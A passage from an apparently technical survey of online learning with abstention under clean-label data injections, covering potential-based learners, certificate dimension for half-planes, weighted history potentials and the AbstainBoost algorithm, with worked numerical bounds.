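When the learner wrongly predicts 0, the box stretches, and at least $\alpha$ past examples each have a coordinate that moves into range. Each example has $p$ coordinates, and the box never shrinks, so coordinates move into range at most $pT$ times. The learner therefore makes at most $pT/\alpha$ mistakes, plus one for the first example with label 1.

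Goel and colleagues allow for $2p$ attackable examples with label 1, the extreme ones in each direction, and $2\alpha$ with label 0. With $\alpha = \sqrt{pT/\log T}$, their theorem then gives $\sqrt{pT\log T}$ mistakes and $2\sqrt{pT\log T} + 2p\log T$ wrongful abstentions. But $2\alpha$ is too small in three or more dimensions, where different sides of the rectangle can have their own groups of attackable examples. In three dimensions there can be $3\alpha$. A safe count is $\alpha$ for each of the $2p$ sides, because an attackable example with label 0 that lies beyond a side must be one of the $\alpha$ examples nearest to that side. With this count, the balanced bound is of order $p\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is also the form in the introduction of the 2023 paper.

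With $p = 5$ (so $d = 10$), the safe count and $\alpha = 293$ give about 17,100 mistakes and 20,100 wrongful abstentions over a million rounds. The published formulas give 8,300 mistakes and 16,800 wrongful abstentions. A learner that knows the clean distribution is guaranteed at most 482 mistakes and wrongful abstentions in total.

Yu and Blanchard also describe the trade-off for rectangles as tight. In two or more dimensions this follows because rectangles can imitate tree paths. The root lies at the origin, and its children lie above and to the right of it, along a diagonal that falls from left to right. Each child's own children lie just above and to the right of that child, in the same arrangement on a much smaller scale, and so on down the tree. A rectangle that starts below the root and has its upper right corner at some node contains only that node and its ancestors. In one dimension,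 rectangles are intervals, which can't imitate tree paths this way, and the neighbour rule keeps errors to order $\log T$.

### The common principle

In both learners, a wrong prediction has to settle at least $\alpha$ old questions. Edelman and Goel turn this into a general method. It starts from a score $f(U; V)$, which measures how much remains uncertain about a set $U$ of $k$ labelled examples when $V$ is the version space left by the other examples. The leave-$k$-out potential of a history $S$ adds up the scores of all its subsets of size $k$:

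$$\rho_f(S) = \sum_{U \subseteq S,\ |U| = k} f\big(U;\ V(S \setminus U)\big),$$

where $V(S \setminus U)$ is the set of hypotheses that agree with the labels in $S$ outside $U$.

When $x$ arrives and its label is in doubt, the learner computes how far the potential would fall under each label. If both falls are less than $\alpha$, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the opposite of the label that gives the larger fall, so a mistake always lowers the potential by at least $\alpha$.

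The method works for scores that are $(m, c, k)$-resilient, which means that they meet three conditions:

- The score always lies between 0 and $c$.
- It never rises when the version space shrinks.
- Any $m$ correctly labelled examples include a set $U$ of size $k$ and a further example $x$, called the witness, such that giving $x$ the wrong label would lower the score of $U$ by at least 1 or contradict the labels of $U$. This must remain true however many correctly labelled examples join the history.

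The last condition is the one that defeats injections. It guarantees progress from a few clean examples whatever the adversary adds around them.

With such a score, the learner satisfies

$$\text{Mistakes} \leq \frac{c\,T^k}{k!\,\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] \leq e\,m\,\big(\alpha + c\,T^{k-1}\big)^{1/k} \ln T.$$

The first bound holds because a new example can only lower the scores of old subsets, so it can raise the potential only through the new subsets that contain it. The whole stream produces at most $T^k/k!$ subsets, each of which adds at most $c$ to the potential, and every mistake lowers the potential by $\alpha$.

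For the second, suppose that $h$ clean examples are attackable. Any $m$ of them include a set and its witness, so there are of order $h^{k+1}$ such combinations, and some example $x$ must be the witness for order $h^k$ different sets. Giving $x$ the wrong label would lower the scores of all those sets. It would also add new terms to the potential, but these total at most $cT^{k-1}$ if the history has at most $T$ examples. If the learner still abstains on $x$, the net fall in the potential is below $\alpha$. So $h$ is at most of order $m(\alpha + cT^{k-1})^{1/k}$, and the rest follows from exchangeability.

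With the best choice of $\alpha$, the expected total is of order $T^{k/(k+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Scores on single examples give $\sqrt{T}$, scores on pairs give $T^{2/3}$, and larger sets give worse rates.

Both 2023 results fit the case $k = 1$. For VC dimension 1, the score of an example is 1 if every example known to have label 1 is at or above it in the tree, and 0 otherwise. This score is $(3,1,1)$-resilient. For rectangles with one corner fixed at the origin, the score counts the coordinates in which the true rectangle might still not reach the example, and it is $(2p+1, p, 1)$-resilient. The general theorem gives a bound proportional to $p\sqrt{T}$, again with $p$ outside the root. Its constants are larger than those of the direct arguments. At VC dimension 1 and a million rounds, it bounds the total by about 21,300, while the direct count above gives 6,200.

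### Inference dimension

Using the method on a new class requires a resilient score. Edelman and Goel found a source of such scores in active learning. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that can ask a person two kinds of question. In the paper's example of film recommendations, the learner can ask whether the person liked a film or which of two films they liked more. Formally, each hypothesis $h$ labels $x$ by the sign of a number $f_h(x)$, and a comparison reveals which of two examples has the larger number.

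The inference dimension is the smallest $k$ such that, for any $k$ examples and any hypothesis, the labels and comparisons among some $k-1$ of the examples determine the label of the remaining one. Thresholds have inference dimension 3, and labels alone are enough to show it. If three points share a label, the labels of the outer two determine that of the middle one. Otherwise the middle point shares its label with exactly one neighbour, and that neighbour's label follows from the labels of the other two points.

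A half-plane gives label 1 to every point on one side of a straight line. A comparison shows which of two points is closer to the line. Among any seven points, there is one whose label can be inferred from the labels and comparisons of the others. At least four of the seven have the same label. Let $q$ be the closest of these to the line. The directions from $q$ to the other three never lead towards the line, so one of the three lies in the angle between the other two. (If $q$ lies between two of the others, its label follows from theirs.) Moving from $q$ in any combination of the two outer directions cannot cross the line, so the middle point has the same label. Kane and colleagues note that the exact inference dimension is 5.

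In the prediction game, the learner gets no answers to comparison questions, but it can work out which answers remain possible. Edelman and Goel define the score of $k-1$ examples as the number of different sets of answers that hypotheses in the version space could give about them. If assigning a label to $x$ would rule out the true answers for many groups of $k-1$ examples, the potential falls by a large amount. With inference dimension $k$, this score gives a total of order $T^{1-1/k}$, or $T^{4/5}$ for half-planes.

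The rate can be far from the best possible. On thresholds it is $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants, while the disagreement-based learner has a guarantee of 28. The method also does not extend directly to higher dimensions. Kane and colleagues show that for half-spaces in three dimensions, no finite number of examples is enough unless the points have limited numerical precision or keep a margin from the boundary.

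### A certificate that reads two points

The exponent $4/5$ comes from scoring sets of four examples and recording every comparison among them. Much less information is enough for half-planes. A certificate is a function that takes a hypothesis and $k-1$ examples and returns one of $n$ values. A class has certificate dimension $k$, with parameters $m$ and $n$, if any $m$ correctly labelled examples include a group of $k$ in which the label of one member $x$ follows from the labels of the other $m-1$ examples and the certificate's value on the other $k-1$ members.

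All $m-1$ other labels can help to determine $x$, but the certificate itself reads only $k-1$ examples. The exponent depends on that smaller number. The rate is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{k}\, n^{1/k} (mT)^{1 - 1/k}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A larger $m$ costs only a constant factor.

For half-planes, write the hypothesis as "label 1 if $w \cdot x \geq b$", where the vector $w$, the normal, is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the region with label 1. The certificate for two points records which of them lies further along $w$, or that they tie. It reads two points and has three values. With it, half-planes have certificate dimension 3, with $m = 7$ and $n = 3$, once the learner has seen one example of each label. (Until then it predicts the only label it has seen, which costs at most two mistakes.)

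In this example, the true label is 1 for points with height at least 0, so the true half-plane has normal $(0,1)$. The label of $(4,5)$ is in question.

| Point | True label | Position along the true normal | Position along the rival's normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(3,2)$ | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| $(1,4)$ | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| $(4,5)$ | 1 (in question) | 5 | −4 |
| $(4,-1)$ | 0 | −1 | −4 |

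The other four labels don't determine the label of $(4,5)$. The half-plane that gives label 1 to points whose first coordinate is at most 3.5 agrees with all four but gives $(4,5)$ label 0. Its normal is $(-1,0)$. The certificate distinguishes this half-plane from the true one, because $(3,2)$ lies further than $(0,1)$ along the true normal but less far along $(-1,0)$.

No other rival can do better. The point $(3,2)$ lies inside the triangle with corners $(0,1)$, $(4,5)$ and $(4,-1)$, so it is a weighted average of them. If $(4,5)$ had label 0, only $(0,1)$ would lie on the 1 side of the boundary, and the other two corners would lie on the 0 side. The point $(3,2)$ would then lie less far along the normal than $(0,1)$, which contradicts the certificate.

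The general proof reduces every case to this one or to an easier one. Among seven examples, four share a label, say 1. If one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its label follows from theirs. Otherwise the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Edelman and Goel take the diagonal that starts at the corner least far along the normal, and add a third corner on the same side of that diagonal as a known example with label 0. By Radon's theorem, any four points in the plane can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls meet. For the three chosen corners and the example labelled 0, this leaves either an arrangement in which the labels alone determine the label of one of the corners, or the triangle of the example.

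The learner never sees the true certificate. It scores each pair by the number of certificate values still possible for that pair, and it predicts when a mistake would eliminate enough of those values. Scoring pairs improves the rate from $T^{4/5}$ to $T^{2/3}$.

At a million rounds these powers are about 63,000 and 10,000, but the constants matter. With $m = 7$, $c = 3$ and $k = 2$, the general theorem's two bounds add up to more than a million even for the best $\alpha$. Summing $\min(1, m/n)$ as above, instead of using the factor $\ln T$, reduces the total to about 380,000. The result established that half-planes can be learned in this model without knowing the distribution, but its guarantee is weak on a stream of this length.

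### Half-planes under clean-label poisoning

Half-planes were a notable test case because a closely related learning problem is impossible for them. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) considered a learner that receives $n$ clean examples, trains once, and must then label a fresh clean example without abstaining. Before training, an attacker who knows the target, the training set and the test example may add any number of correctly labelled examples. The attackable rate is the probability that the attacker can make the learner err on the test example. A class is robustly learnable if, for any target and distribution, enough training data makes this rate as small as desired with high probability.

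Blum and colleagues proved that linear classifiers are not robustly learnable in two or more dimensions. The idea is easiest to see in three dimensions. Suppose the target's boundary plane cuts a sphere in a circle, the clean examples are uniform on that circle, and points on the boundary have label 1. Given a test point on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size on the sphere, touching the first only at the test point. It then adds as many points from the second circle as there are training examples, all with their true label, 0. The training data now contain equally many points from each circle, and the test point lies on both. A second linear classifier fits every training label but gives the test point label 0. If the target is chosen at random, the two classifiers are equally likely, so any learner errs with probability 1/2. The attack works on every test point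 outside the training set, however large that set is.

Abstention alone would not solve this problem. If the learner abstained on the test point, it would be abstaining on a clean example, and the attacker could force this every time. The prediction game protects the learner because each injection uses up a round, whereas the attacker on the sphere can discard each circle of $n$ points before the next attack. Blum and colleagues show that, in their own setting, limiting the attacker to at most $t$ added examples makes every class of VC dimension $d$ robustly learnable to rate $\varepsilon$ from about $dt/\varepsilon$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

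The half-plane theorem is consistent with this. Its bound on the number of attackable examples grows with the horizon $T$ and is of order $T^{2/3}$ at the best $\alpha$. If the stream contains fewer clean examples than this bound, they may all be attackable, as on the sphere. The theorem guarantees only that the number of attackable examples is small compared with $T$.

The learner in the prediction game needs abstention because it must also respond to the injected examples. Blum and colleagues prove that every class of VC dimension 1 is robustly learnable without abstention, as are rectangles and unions of intervals. For VC dimension 1, their learner uses the same tree and predicts 1 only at or above the deepest known 1, so correctly labelled injections can correct its errors but never cause one. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, yet in the prediction game the midpoint attack forces endless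 mistakes on any learner that always answers. Neither problem is simply a harder version of the other, since half-planes are not robustly learnable in Blum and colleagues' setting, where the learner faces a new unlimited attack at every test point.

### Which rates still stand

Later in 2026, general results improved on several of these bounds. Yu and Blanchard's first method for all classes of finite VC dimension gave a bound of $T^{3/4}$, which is worse than the $T^{2/3}$ bound for half-planes. However, its version for adaptive adversaries covered linear classifiers in every dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then proved bounds of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for every class against oblivious adversaries, and about $\sqrt{T}$ for linear classifiers in any fixed dimension against adaptive ones.

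| Class | Class-specific learner, adaptive adversary | Later general result, oblivious adversary | Later general result, adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | no improvement |
| Rectangles in $p$ dimensions | $p\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\sqrt{pT}$ | no improvement |
| Half-planes | $T^{2/3}$, with logarithms | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$, with logarithms |

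Later learners therefore improve on the half-plane rate against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. Only learners that assume an oblivious adversary improve on the 2023 learners for VC dimension 1 and for rectangles, because the general bounds against adaptive adversaries have higher powers of $\log T$. Edelman and Goel's method is also still useful against adaptive adversaries, since it applies to any class with a resilient score, while the general result requires a different structural condition. Nobody has yet shown that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against an adaptive adversary without knowing the distribution.

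## Any class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown and injections are fixed in advance

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution can handle every class of finite VC dimension if the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the expected total error from Yu and Blanchard's $T^{3/4}$ to order $\sqrt{dT}$, which matches the lower bound for tree paths. Their learner uses nearly the same rule as the weighted-potential learner for a known distribution, but it computes the potential from the history, including the injections.

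### Leaving out part of the history

A learner that knows $D$ can calculate the probability that its version space shatters $k$ fresh clean draws. Goel and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a learner without $D$ might use past examples instead. It would set aside $k$ examples from the history, keep the labels of all the others, and check whether the hypotheses that fit those labels shatter the $k$ examples. Call a set of past examples open if they do. For a history $S$ of $n$ examples, the estimate is the fraction of sets of size $k$ that are open:

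$$\tilde\rho_k(S) = \frac{\text{number of open sets of size } k}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

On a clean stream, this is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the version space left by $n-k$ clean examples shatters $k$ fresh ones. Because a history of length $n$ contains about $n^k/k!$ sets of size $k$, the estimate might also be precise enough for the level-by-level learner, which has to recognize probabilities as small as $T^{-k}$.

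Injected duplicates make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the class is thresholds and the learner has seen ten clean examples drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The largest with label 0 is 0.45 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.60. Only these two examples are open on their own, because the label of each of the other eight is determined by the labels of the remaining nine. The estimate for $k=1$ is therefore 2/10, reasonably close to 0.15, the true probability that a clean draw falls between 0.45 and 0.60.

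Now the adversary injects 990 copies of 0.10. The gap is still 0.15 wide, but the estimate falls to 2/1,000. The adversary can reduce the estimate to zero by injecting one copy each of 0.45 and 0.60, because the label of either point is still fixed by its other copy when the learner leaves one out. A level-by-level learner would conclude that clean examples almost never fall in the gap and would abstain there, although 15% of clean draws land in it.

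Goel and colleagues saw that injections could make the estimates arbitrarily inaccurate. They suggested that a proof should use such estimates to track progress without relying on their accuracy.

### A sum instead of an average

Blanchard and colleagues keep the open sets but drop the division by $\binom{n}{k}$. Their weighted history potential adds up all open sets of every size, with a weight that depends on the size:

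$$\widehat\Theta_\beta(S) = \sum_{U \text{ open in } S} \beta^{|U|}.$$

The sum runs over positions in the history, so two copies of an example count as two positions. The empty set is always open and contributes 1. The class shatters every open set, so no open set has more than $d$ elements.

In the threshold example the potential is $1 + 2\beta$, and the 990 copies of 0.10 leave it unchanged. The copies of 0.45 and 0.60 would still lower it to 1, so the sum measures the clean distribution no better than the average does. But the proofs below need only that the sum cannot grow quickly and does not depend on the order of the history.

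The learner treats each new example $x$ as follows:

1. It computes $P_0$ and $P_1$, the values that the potential would take if $x$ joined the history with label 0 or with label 1.
2. If both exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.
3. It adds $x$ to the history with its true label, even if it abstained.

If earlier labels determine the label of $x$, the wrong label would contradict the history, so no set would be open, not even the empty one, and the potential would be 0. The learner therefore never abstains on such an $x$ and always predicts its label correctly.

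Here $\beta$ is well below 1, whereas a learner that knows $D$ may set it to a million. The values differ because this potential counts sets, while the earlier one used probabilities. There are about $n^k/k!$ sets of size $k$, so $n\beta$ now has roughly the role that $\beta$ had before.

The leave-$k$-out potential of Edelman and Goel is also an unnormalized sum, but it uses sets of a fixed size $k$, and its rates get worse as $k$ grows. With geometric weights and a ratio-based rule, the exponent of $T$ no longer depends on the size of the sets.

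### Children of the root

In the class of tree paths, for example, suppose the learner has seen $m$ different children of the root, all with label 0. Each child is open on its own, because the path could run through it if the learner ignored its label. No two children are open together, because no path runs through both. The potential is therefore $1 + m\beta$.

When another child arrives, label 0 would make it one more open example and raise the potential to $1 + (m+1)\beta$. Label 1 would settle all the earlier children and leave only the new one open, for a potential of $1 + \beta$. The learner abstains as long as

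$$1 + \beta > \tfrac{3}{4}(1 + m\beta), \quad \text{that is,} \quad m < \frac{1}{3\beta} + \frac{4}{3}.$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, it abstains on the first 335 children and then predicts 0:

| Children seen | Potential now | Three quarters of it | If the new label is 0 | If the new label is 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.001 | 1.001 | abstain |
| 100 | 1.100 | 0.825 | 1.101 | 1.001 | abstain |
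| 334 | 1.334 | 1.0005 | 1.335 | 1.001 | abstain |
| 335 | 1.335 | 1.00125 | 1.336 | 1.001 | predict 0 |

The 2023 learner for VC dimension 1 behaves the same way on these examples, predicting 0 once a mistake would settle $\alpha$ earlier examples. The new learner doesn't require knowledge of the class's tree structure.

On thresholds with $\beta \leq 1/4$, it abstains everywhere in the gap, like the disagreement-based learner. Either label would leave at least one open example at the edge of the gap, so neither can reduce the potential by a quarter.

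### The bound on mistakes

When a labelled example $z$ joins the history, the potential grows by at most a factor of $1 + \beta$. To see this, take any set that is open in the longer history:

- If it doesn't contain $z$, it was already open before, because the new label can only add a constraint.
- If it contains $z$, the rest of the set was open before. The rest has a weight $1/\beta$ times as large.

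The first group therefore adds up to at most the old potential, and the second to at most $\beta$ times the old potential.

A mistake, by contrast, multiplies the potential by at most 3/4. The learner predicted the label with the larger value, so the true label has the smaller one, which is at most three quarters of the old potential. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so after $M$ mistakes in $T$ rounds,

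$$1 \leq \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^M (1+\beta)^{T-M}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad M \leq \frac{\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3) + \ln(1+\beta)}\,T.$$

For small $\beta$ this is about $3.5\,\beta T$. The bound holds on every stream, whatever the adversary does, and doesn't involve the VC dimension.

When $D$ is known, the potential never grows, so the learner makes at most logarithmically many mistakes in $\beta$. But here each round may add a little uncertainty, which the adversary can let build up and then use to cause further mistakes.

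The adversary can force mistakes efficiently on tree paths. With $\beta = 0.001$, it first injects 335 children of the root with label 0 and then one with label 1, which the learner gets wrong. It then moves down to the children of the node labelled 1. From there it can force a mistake every 335 rounds, or about 2,985 in a million rounds, compared with the bound of 3,462.

### Only a few positions can cause an abstention

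The bound on wrongful abstentions starts with a fact about any history $S$, clean or not. We call position $i$ bad if the learner would abstain when the example there is removed from $S$ and presented again at the end. At most about $2d/\beta$ positions are bad, however long $S$ is.

To prove this, imagine drawing an open set at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Let $p_i$ be the chance that it contains position $i$. These chances add up to the average size of the set, so

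$$\sum_i p_i \leq d.$$

It remains to show that every bad position has a $p_i$ of at least about $\beta/2$.

Write $S_{-i}$ for the history without position $i$, and $w_i$ for the total weight of the open sets that contain it, so that $p_i = w_i/\widehat\Theta_\beta(S)$. When the example reappears, the learner compares the potentials $P_i(0)$ and $P_i(1)$ that would result from its two possible labels. These satisfy

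$$P_i(0) + P_i(1) \leq \widehat\Theta_\beta(S_{-i}) + \left(\frac{1}{\beta} + 2\right) w_i.$$

The first term and the $1/\beta$ come from sets that don't contain $i$. As in the proof for a known distribution, such a set can be open under both labels only if it stays open when $i$ is added. Adding $i$ multiplies the set's weight by $\beta$, so the sets that count twice have a total weight of $w_i/\beta$. The 2 comes from sets that do contain $i$. The learner ignores the label of $i$ when it checks these sets, so they count under both labels.

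If position $i$ is bad, the left side exceeds $\tfrac{3}{2}\widehat\Theta_\beta(S_{-i})$. Then $(1/\beta + 2)\,w_i$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\widehat\Theta_\beta(S_{-i})$, which is at least $\widehat\Theta_\beta(S)/(2(1+\beta))$ by the growth bound. Rearranging gives

$$p_i > \frac{\beta}{2(1+\beta)(1+2\beta)}.$$

Since the $p_i$ add up to at most $d$, the number of bad positions is at most

$$m = \frac{2d\,(1+\beta)(1+2\beta)}{\beta}.$$

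### Replaying the clean examples in random order

The count of bad positions says nothing about which examples are clean. Exchangeability supplies the connection, much as it did for attackable points.

At the $i$th clean round, with all earlier injections fixed, the history consists of these injections and $i-1$ clean examples. Because the potential does not depend on order, the learner would make the same decision if all the injections had come first and the clean examples afterwards. The learner abstains exactly when the newest clean example is in a bad position in this rearranged history.

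The $i$ clean examples are equally likely to have arrived in any order, and reordering them leaves the injections unchanged. The newest is therefore as likely as any other to be in one of the bad positions, of which there are at most $m$. The probability of a wrongful abstention is at most $m/i$, and the expected total is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \min\left(1, \frac{m}{i}\right) \leq m\left(1 + \ln\frac{T}{m}\right).$$

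This is of order $(d/\beta)\log T$. With $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.006$, at most 3,393 positions are bad. The learner makes at most 20,370 mistakes and about 22,690 expected wrongful abstentions. Together these are about 43,000 errors, or 4.3% of the stream. The guarantee for a learner that knows $D$ is 482.

The general learner can also have weaker guarantees than learners built for particular classes. At VC dimension 1 with $\beta = 0.002$, the same calculation gives a total of about 14,850, while the direct count for the 2023 learner gave 6,200. On single intervals, the learners also behave differently. If $\beta = \sqrt{2/T} \approx 0.0014$ and every label so far is 0, the new learner abstains on about 240 different examples before it starts predicting, whereas the neighbour rule predicts as soon as a new example has examples labelled 0 on both sides.

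### Weights that grow with age

The simple learner's expected abstentions include a factor of $\log T$ because the bound $m/i$ falls slowly. Once the learner has seen more than $m$ clean examples, the bound allows about $0.7m$ more wrongful abstentions each time that number doubles.

Blanchard and colleagues remove this factor by giving older examples more weight. At round $t$, the example from round $u$ has weight

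$$\lambda_{u,t} = \beta\left(1 + (t-u)\frac{\beta}{d}\right),$$

and the weight of an open set is the product of the weights of its members. A new example has weight $\beta$, as before, and its weight doubles after $d/\beta$ rounds. For $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta = \sqrt{d/T} \approx 0.0032$, this takes about 3,160 rounds. By the end of the stream, the very first example has a weight of about 1.

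With these weights, the learner predicts more readily when a mistake would settle old examples. In the tree example with $\beta = 0.001$, it starts predicting after 293 consecutive children instead of 335.

The price is a faster-growing potential. The weight of each old example rises by at most a factor of $1 + \beta/d$ per round, and an open set has at most $d$ members, so the rise in weights adds at most a factor of $e^\beta$ to the growth. The potential can then grow by $e^{2\beta}$ a round, and the mistake bound becomes

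$$\text{Mistakes} \leq \frac{2\beta}{\ln(4/3) + 2\beta}\,T,$$

about twice the earlier bound for the same $\beta$.

The bound on abstentions needs a new proof, because the potential now depends on the order of the history. Blanchard and colleagues swap the newest clean example with an earlier one. If the newest of $i$ clean examples makes the learner abstain, it must belong to open sets that would matter even more if it had arrived earlier, since it would have a larger weight. If it took the place of a clean example with weight $a$, its chance of belonging to a randomly drawn open set would typically be at least of order $\min(a, 1)$.

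Adding these chances over all $i$ possible places gives a total of order

$$i \cdot \min\left(\beta + \frac{\beta^2 i}{d},\ 1\right),$$

apart from a correction of at most $d$. But in any one ordering, the chances of all the clean examples add up to at most $d$. Only a small share of the orderings can therefore lead to an abstention. Once $i$ is well above $d/\beta$, the probability is at most of order

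$$\left(\frac{d}{\beta i}\right)^2 + \frac{d}{i}.$$

With constant weights, the total over the $i$ places would be only of order $\beta i$, which leads back to $d/(\beta i)$. The squared term falls fast enough that its sum beyond $i = d/\beta$ is of order $d/\beta$, with no logarithm. The term $d/i$ still produces a logarithm, but without the large factor $1/\beta$. For $\beta \leq 1/4$, the result against any oblivious adversary is

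$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] \leq C\,\frac{d}{\beta} + C\,d\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{\beta T}{d}\right).$$

The theorem establishes the better rate but doesn't specify the constant $C$, so it doesn't show whether the age weights improve the guarantee at a million rounds.

### The optimal tradeoff

Mistakes are of order $\beta T$ and wrongful abstentions of order $d/\beta$, so their product is of order $dT$ whatever the choice of $\beta$. With $\beta$ proportional to $T^{\alpha-1}$, for any fixed $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, the learner achieves

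$$\text{Mistakes} = O(T^\alpha) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] = O(d\,T^{1-\alpha}).$$

Setting $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$ balances the two and gives a total of order $\sqrt{dT}$ whenever $T \geq 16d$. For $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the orders of magnitude are as follows, ignoring constants:

| Setting | Mistakes | Expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1/4$ | 32 | 316,000 |
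| $\alpha = 1/2$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| balanced | 3,162 | 3,162 |
| $\alpha = 3/4$ | 31,600 | 316 |

The lower bound for several trees shows that, for every $\alpha$, no algorithm can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. This determines how the best guarantee over all classes of VC dimension $d$ depends on $d$ and $T$ when the adversary is oblivious and the learner has full feedback.

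The constants in the lower and upper bounds are still far apart. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, counting the risky rounds on tree paths directly gives a lower bound of 1,368 on the total, while the upper bound for the simple learner is about 43,000.

### Clean examples in random order

The bound on wrongful abstentions requires only that the clean examples be equally likely to arrive in any order, not that they be independent draws. Blanchard and colleagues therefore extend the guarantee to a stronger adversary, which chooses the clean examples as well as the injections. Before the stream starts, this adversary fixes the target, the clean rounds, the injected examples and a pool of clean examples. A random shuffle then assigns the pool's examples to the clean rounds.

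This version does not require a clean distribution. The pool could be a hospital's existing patient records, read in random order, with other correctly labelled cases inserted between them. The learner for known $D$ does not extend in this way, because its proof compares each clean example with fresh draws from $D$.

The adversary may use the pool to choose its injections, for example by injecting copies of pool members. But it must choose them without knowing when each member will arrive.

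### An adversary that copies each clean example

An adversary that sees the order can defeat this learner completely. Suppose each hypothesis assigns label 1 to a single point of $[0,1]$, the target's point is 0.5, and clean examples are uniform. The adversary allows a clean draw on every odd round and injects a copy of it on the next round.

Every past example then has a copy in the history that fixes its label, so no nonempty set is open and the potential is 1. When a new clean example arrives, either label would raise the potential to $1 + \beta$, so the learner abstains. Its copy then fixes its label, and the potential returns to 1. In a million rounds, the learner abstains on all 500,000 clean examples. The age weights don't change this, because a new example has weight $\beta$ in either version.

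The count of bad positions is still correct here. Just after a clean example arrives, it is the only one without a copy, so the history has exactly one bad position. If the injections were fixed, the newest of $i$ clean examples would be in that position with probability only $1/i$. But the adversary has copied all the earlier clean examples, so the newest is always in the bad position. The replay argument no longer applies because reordering the clean examples would also change the injections.

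Discarding exact duplicates would not be enough to protect the learner. Every point in the domain could have two versions that no hypothesis distinguishes. If clean draws always took the first version, the adversary would inject the second.

The 2023 learner for VC dimension 1 withstands this attack, since the copies only make it start predicting sooner.

In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) found a similar divide when the learner trains once and must then label a fresh clean example without abstaining. The training set contains $n$ clean draws and any number of correctly labelled additions. They studied the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which errs with probability at most $d/(n+1)$ on clean data.

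That algorithm lists every labelling that the class allows on the training examples and the test example together. For each pair of labellings that differ on exactly one example, it chooses in advance which to prefer, so that each labelling is rejected in at most $d$ pairs. The algorithm therefore makes at most $d$ errors when each example is held out in turn, and this count is used in the same way as the count of bad positions.

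The bound of $d/(n+1)$ holds for any number of added examples if the adversary fixes them in advance. But an adversary that sees the clean sample first can force an expected error of 1/4 with $n$ additions, even when the VC dimension is 1. This is a weakness of the algorithm, since any rule that outputs a hypothesis consistent with all the training labels still has an expected error of order $d\log(n/d)/n$.

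## Linear classifiers against an adversary that reacts

Several learners can handle linear classifiers when the clean distribution is unknown and the adversary adapts, but whether this is possible for VC classes in general is still open. A linear classifier in $p$ dimensions gives label 1 to the points $x$ with $w \cdot x \geq b$, so half-planes are the case $p = 2$, and the VC dimension is $p + 1$. In any fixed dimension, the best learners keep mistakes and wrongful abstentions to about $\sqrt{T}$ each over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. However, the factors that depend on the dimension are so large that most of these guarantees give no useful bound for a million rounds in ten dimensions.

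### Reordering the clean examples changes the injections

The replay argument fails once later injections depend on earlier clean draws, as the adversary that copies each clean example showed. Each order of the clean examples then produces a different history, and the limit on bad positions applies only within a single history.

The adversary still cannot influence a fresh clean draw. If the learner had a set of examples it knew to be clean, that set and the next clean draw would be exchangeable, whatever the adversary had injected. The learner isn't given such a set, but some subset of its past rounds would serve as one.

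### One candidate for every set of rounds

AbstainBoost, which Yu and Blanchard presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), tries all of these sets. For each set of rounds up to a certain size, and each way of labelling the examples in it, the algorithm runs a separate weak learner that treats the set as its clean bank. These candidates work as follows:

1. Until the last round of its set, a candidate predicts its guessed labels on the rounds in the set and abstains on all others.
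2. It then divides the bank into $m$ blocks of $N$ examples. In each block, it calculates the fraction of subsets of size $k$ that its version space shatters, and it takes the median over the blocks as its estimate of the $k$-shattering probability.
3. For the rest of the stream it runs the modified level-by-level learner with these estimates.

The median makes the estimates reliable. A single block's estimate falls within two standard deviations of the true probability at least three quarters of the time. The median can fall outside this range only if at least half the blocks' estimates do, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows.

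Nearly all the candidates are useless, because their banks contain injections or their guessed labels are wrong. One candidate, however, has a bank of exactly the first $mN$ clean rounds, with the correct labels. It makes no errors while collecting this bank. Afterwards, the earlier guarantee for a learner with a supply of clean examples applies, so it makes fewer than $5d^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes and at most $18\varepsilon T$ expected wrongful abstentions.

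### Combining candidates that abstain

The learner doesn't know which candidate is the good one. Standard methods for combining experts only limit mistakes, whereas here the learner must also avoid abstaining much more often than the good candidate. Yu and Blanchard use the fact that a candidate with at most $M$ mistakes in $s$ predictions is wrong at most a fraction $M/s$ of the time, which is small if it predicts often. Their procedure for $L$ candidates is roughly this:

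1. Ignore any candidate that has already made $M$ mistakes.
2. Assign the round to a layer according to how many candidates predict. The first layer takes rounds on which more than half of them do, the second takes rounds on which between a quarter and a half do, and so on.
3. Within the layer, discard each candidate's first $s$ predictions. If enough predictions remain, follow the majority. Otherwise pass the round to a lower layer.
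4. Abstain if no predictions remain.

(Each layer also has to find out how many early predictions to discard, up to the limit $s$. It does this with a standard weighted vote.)
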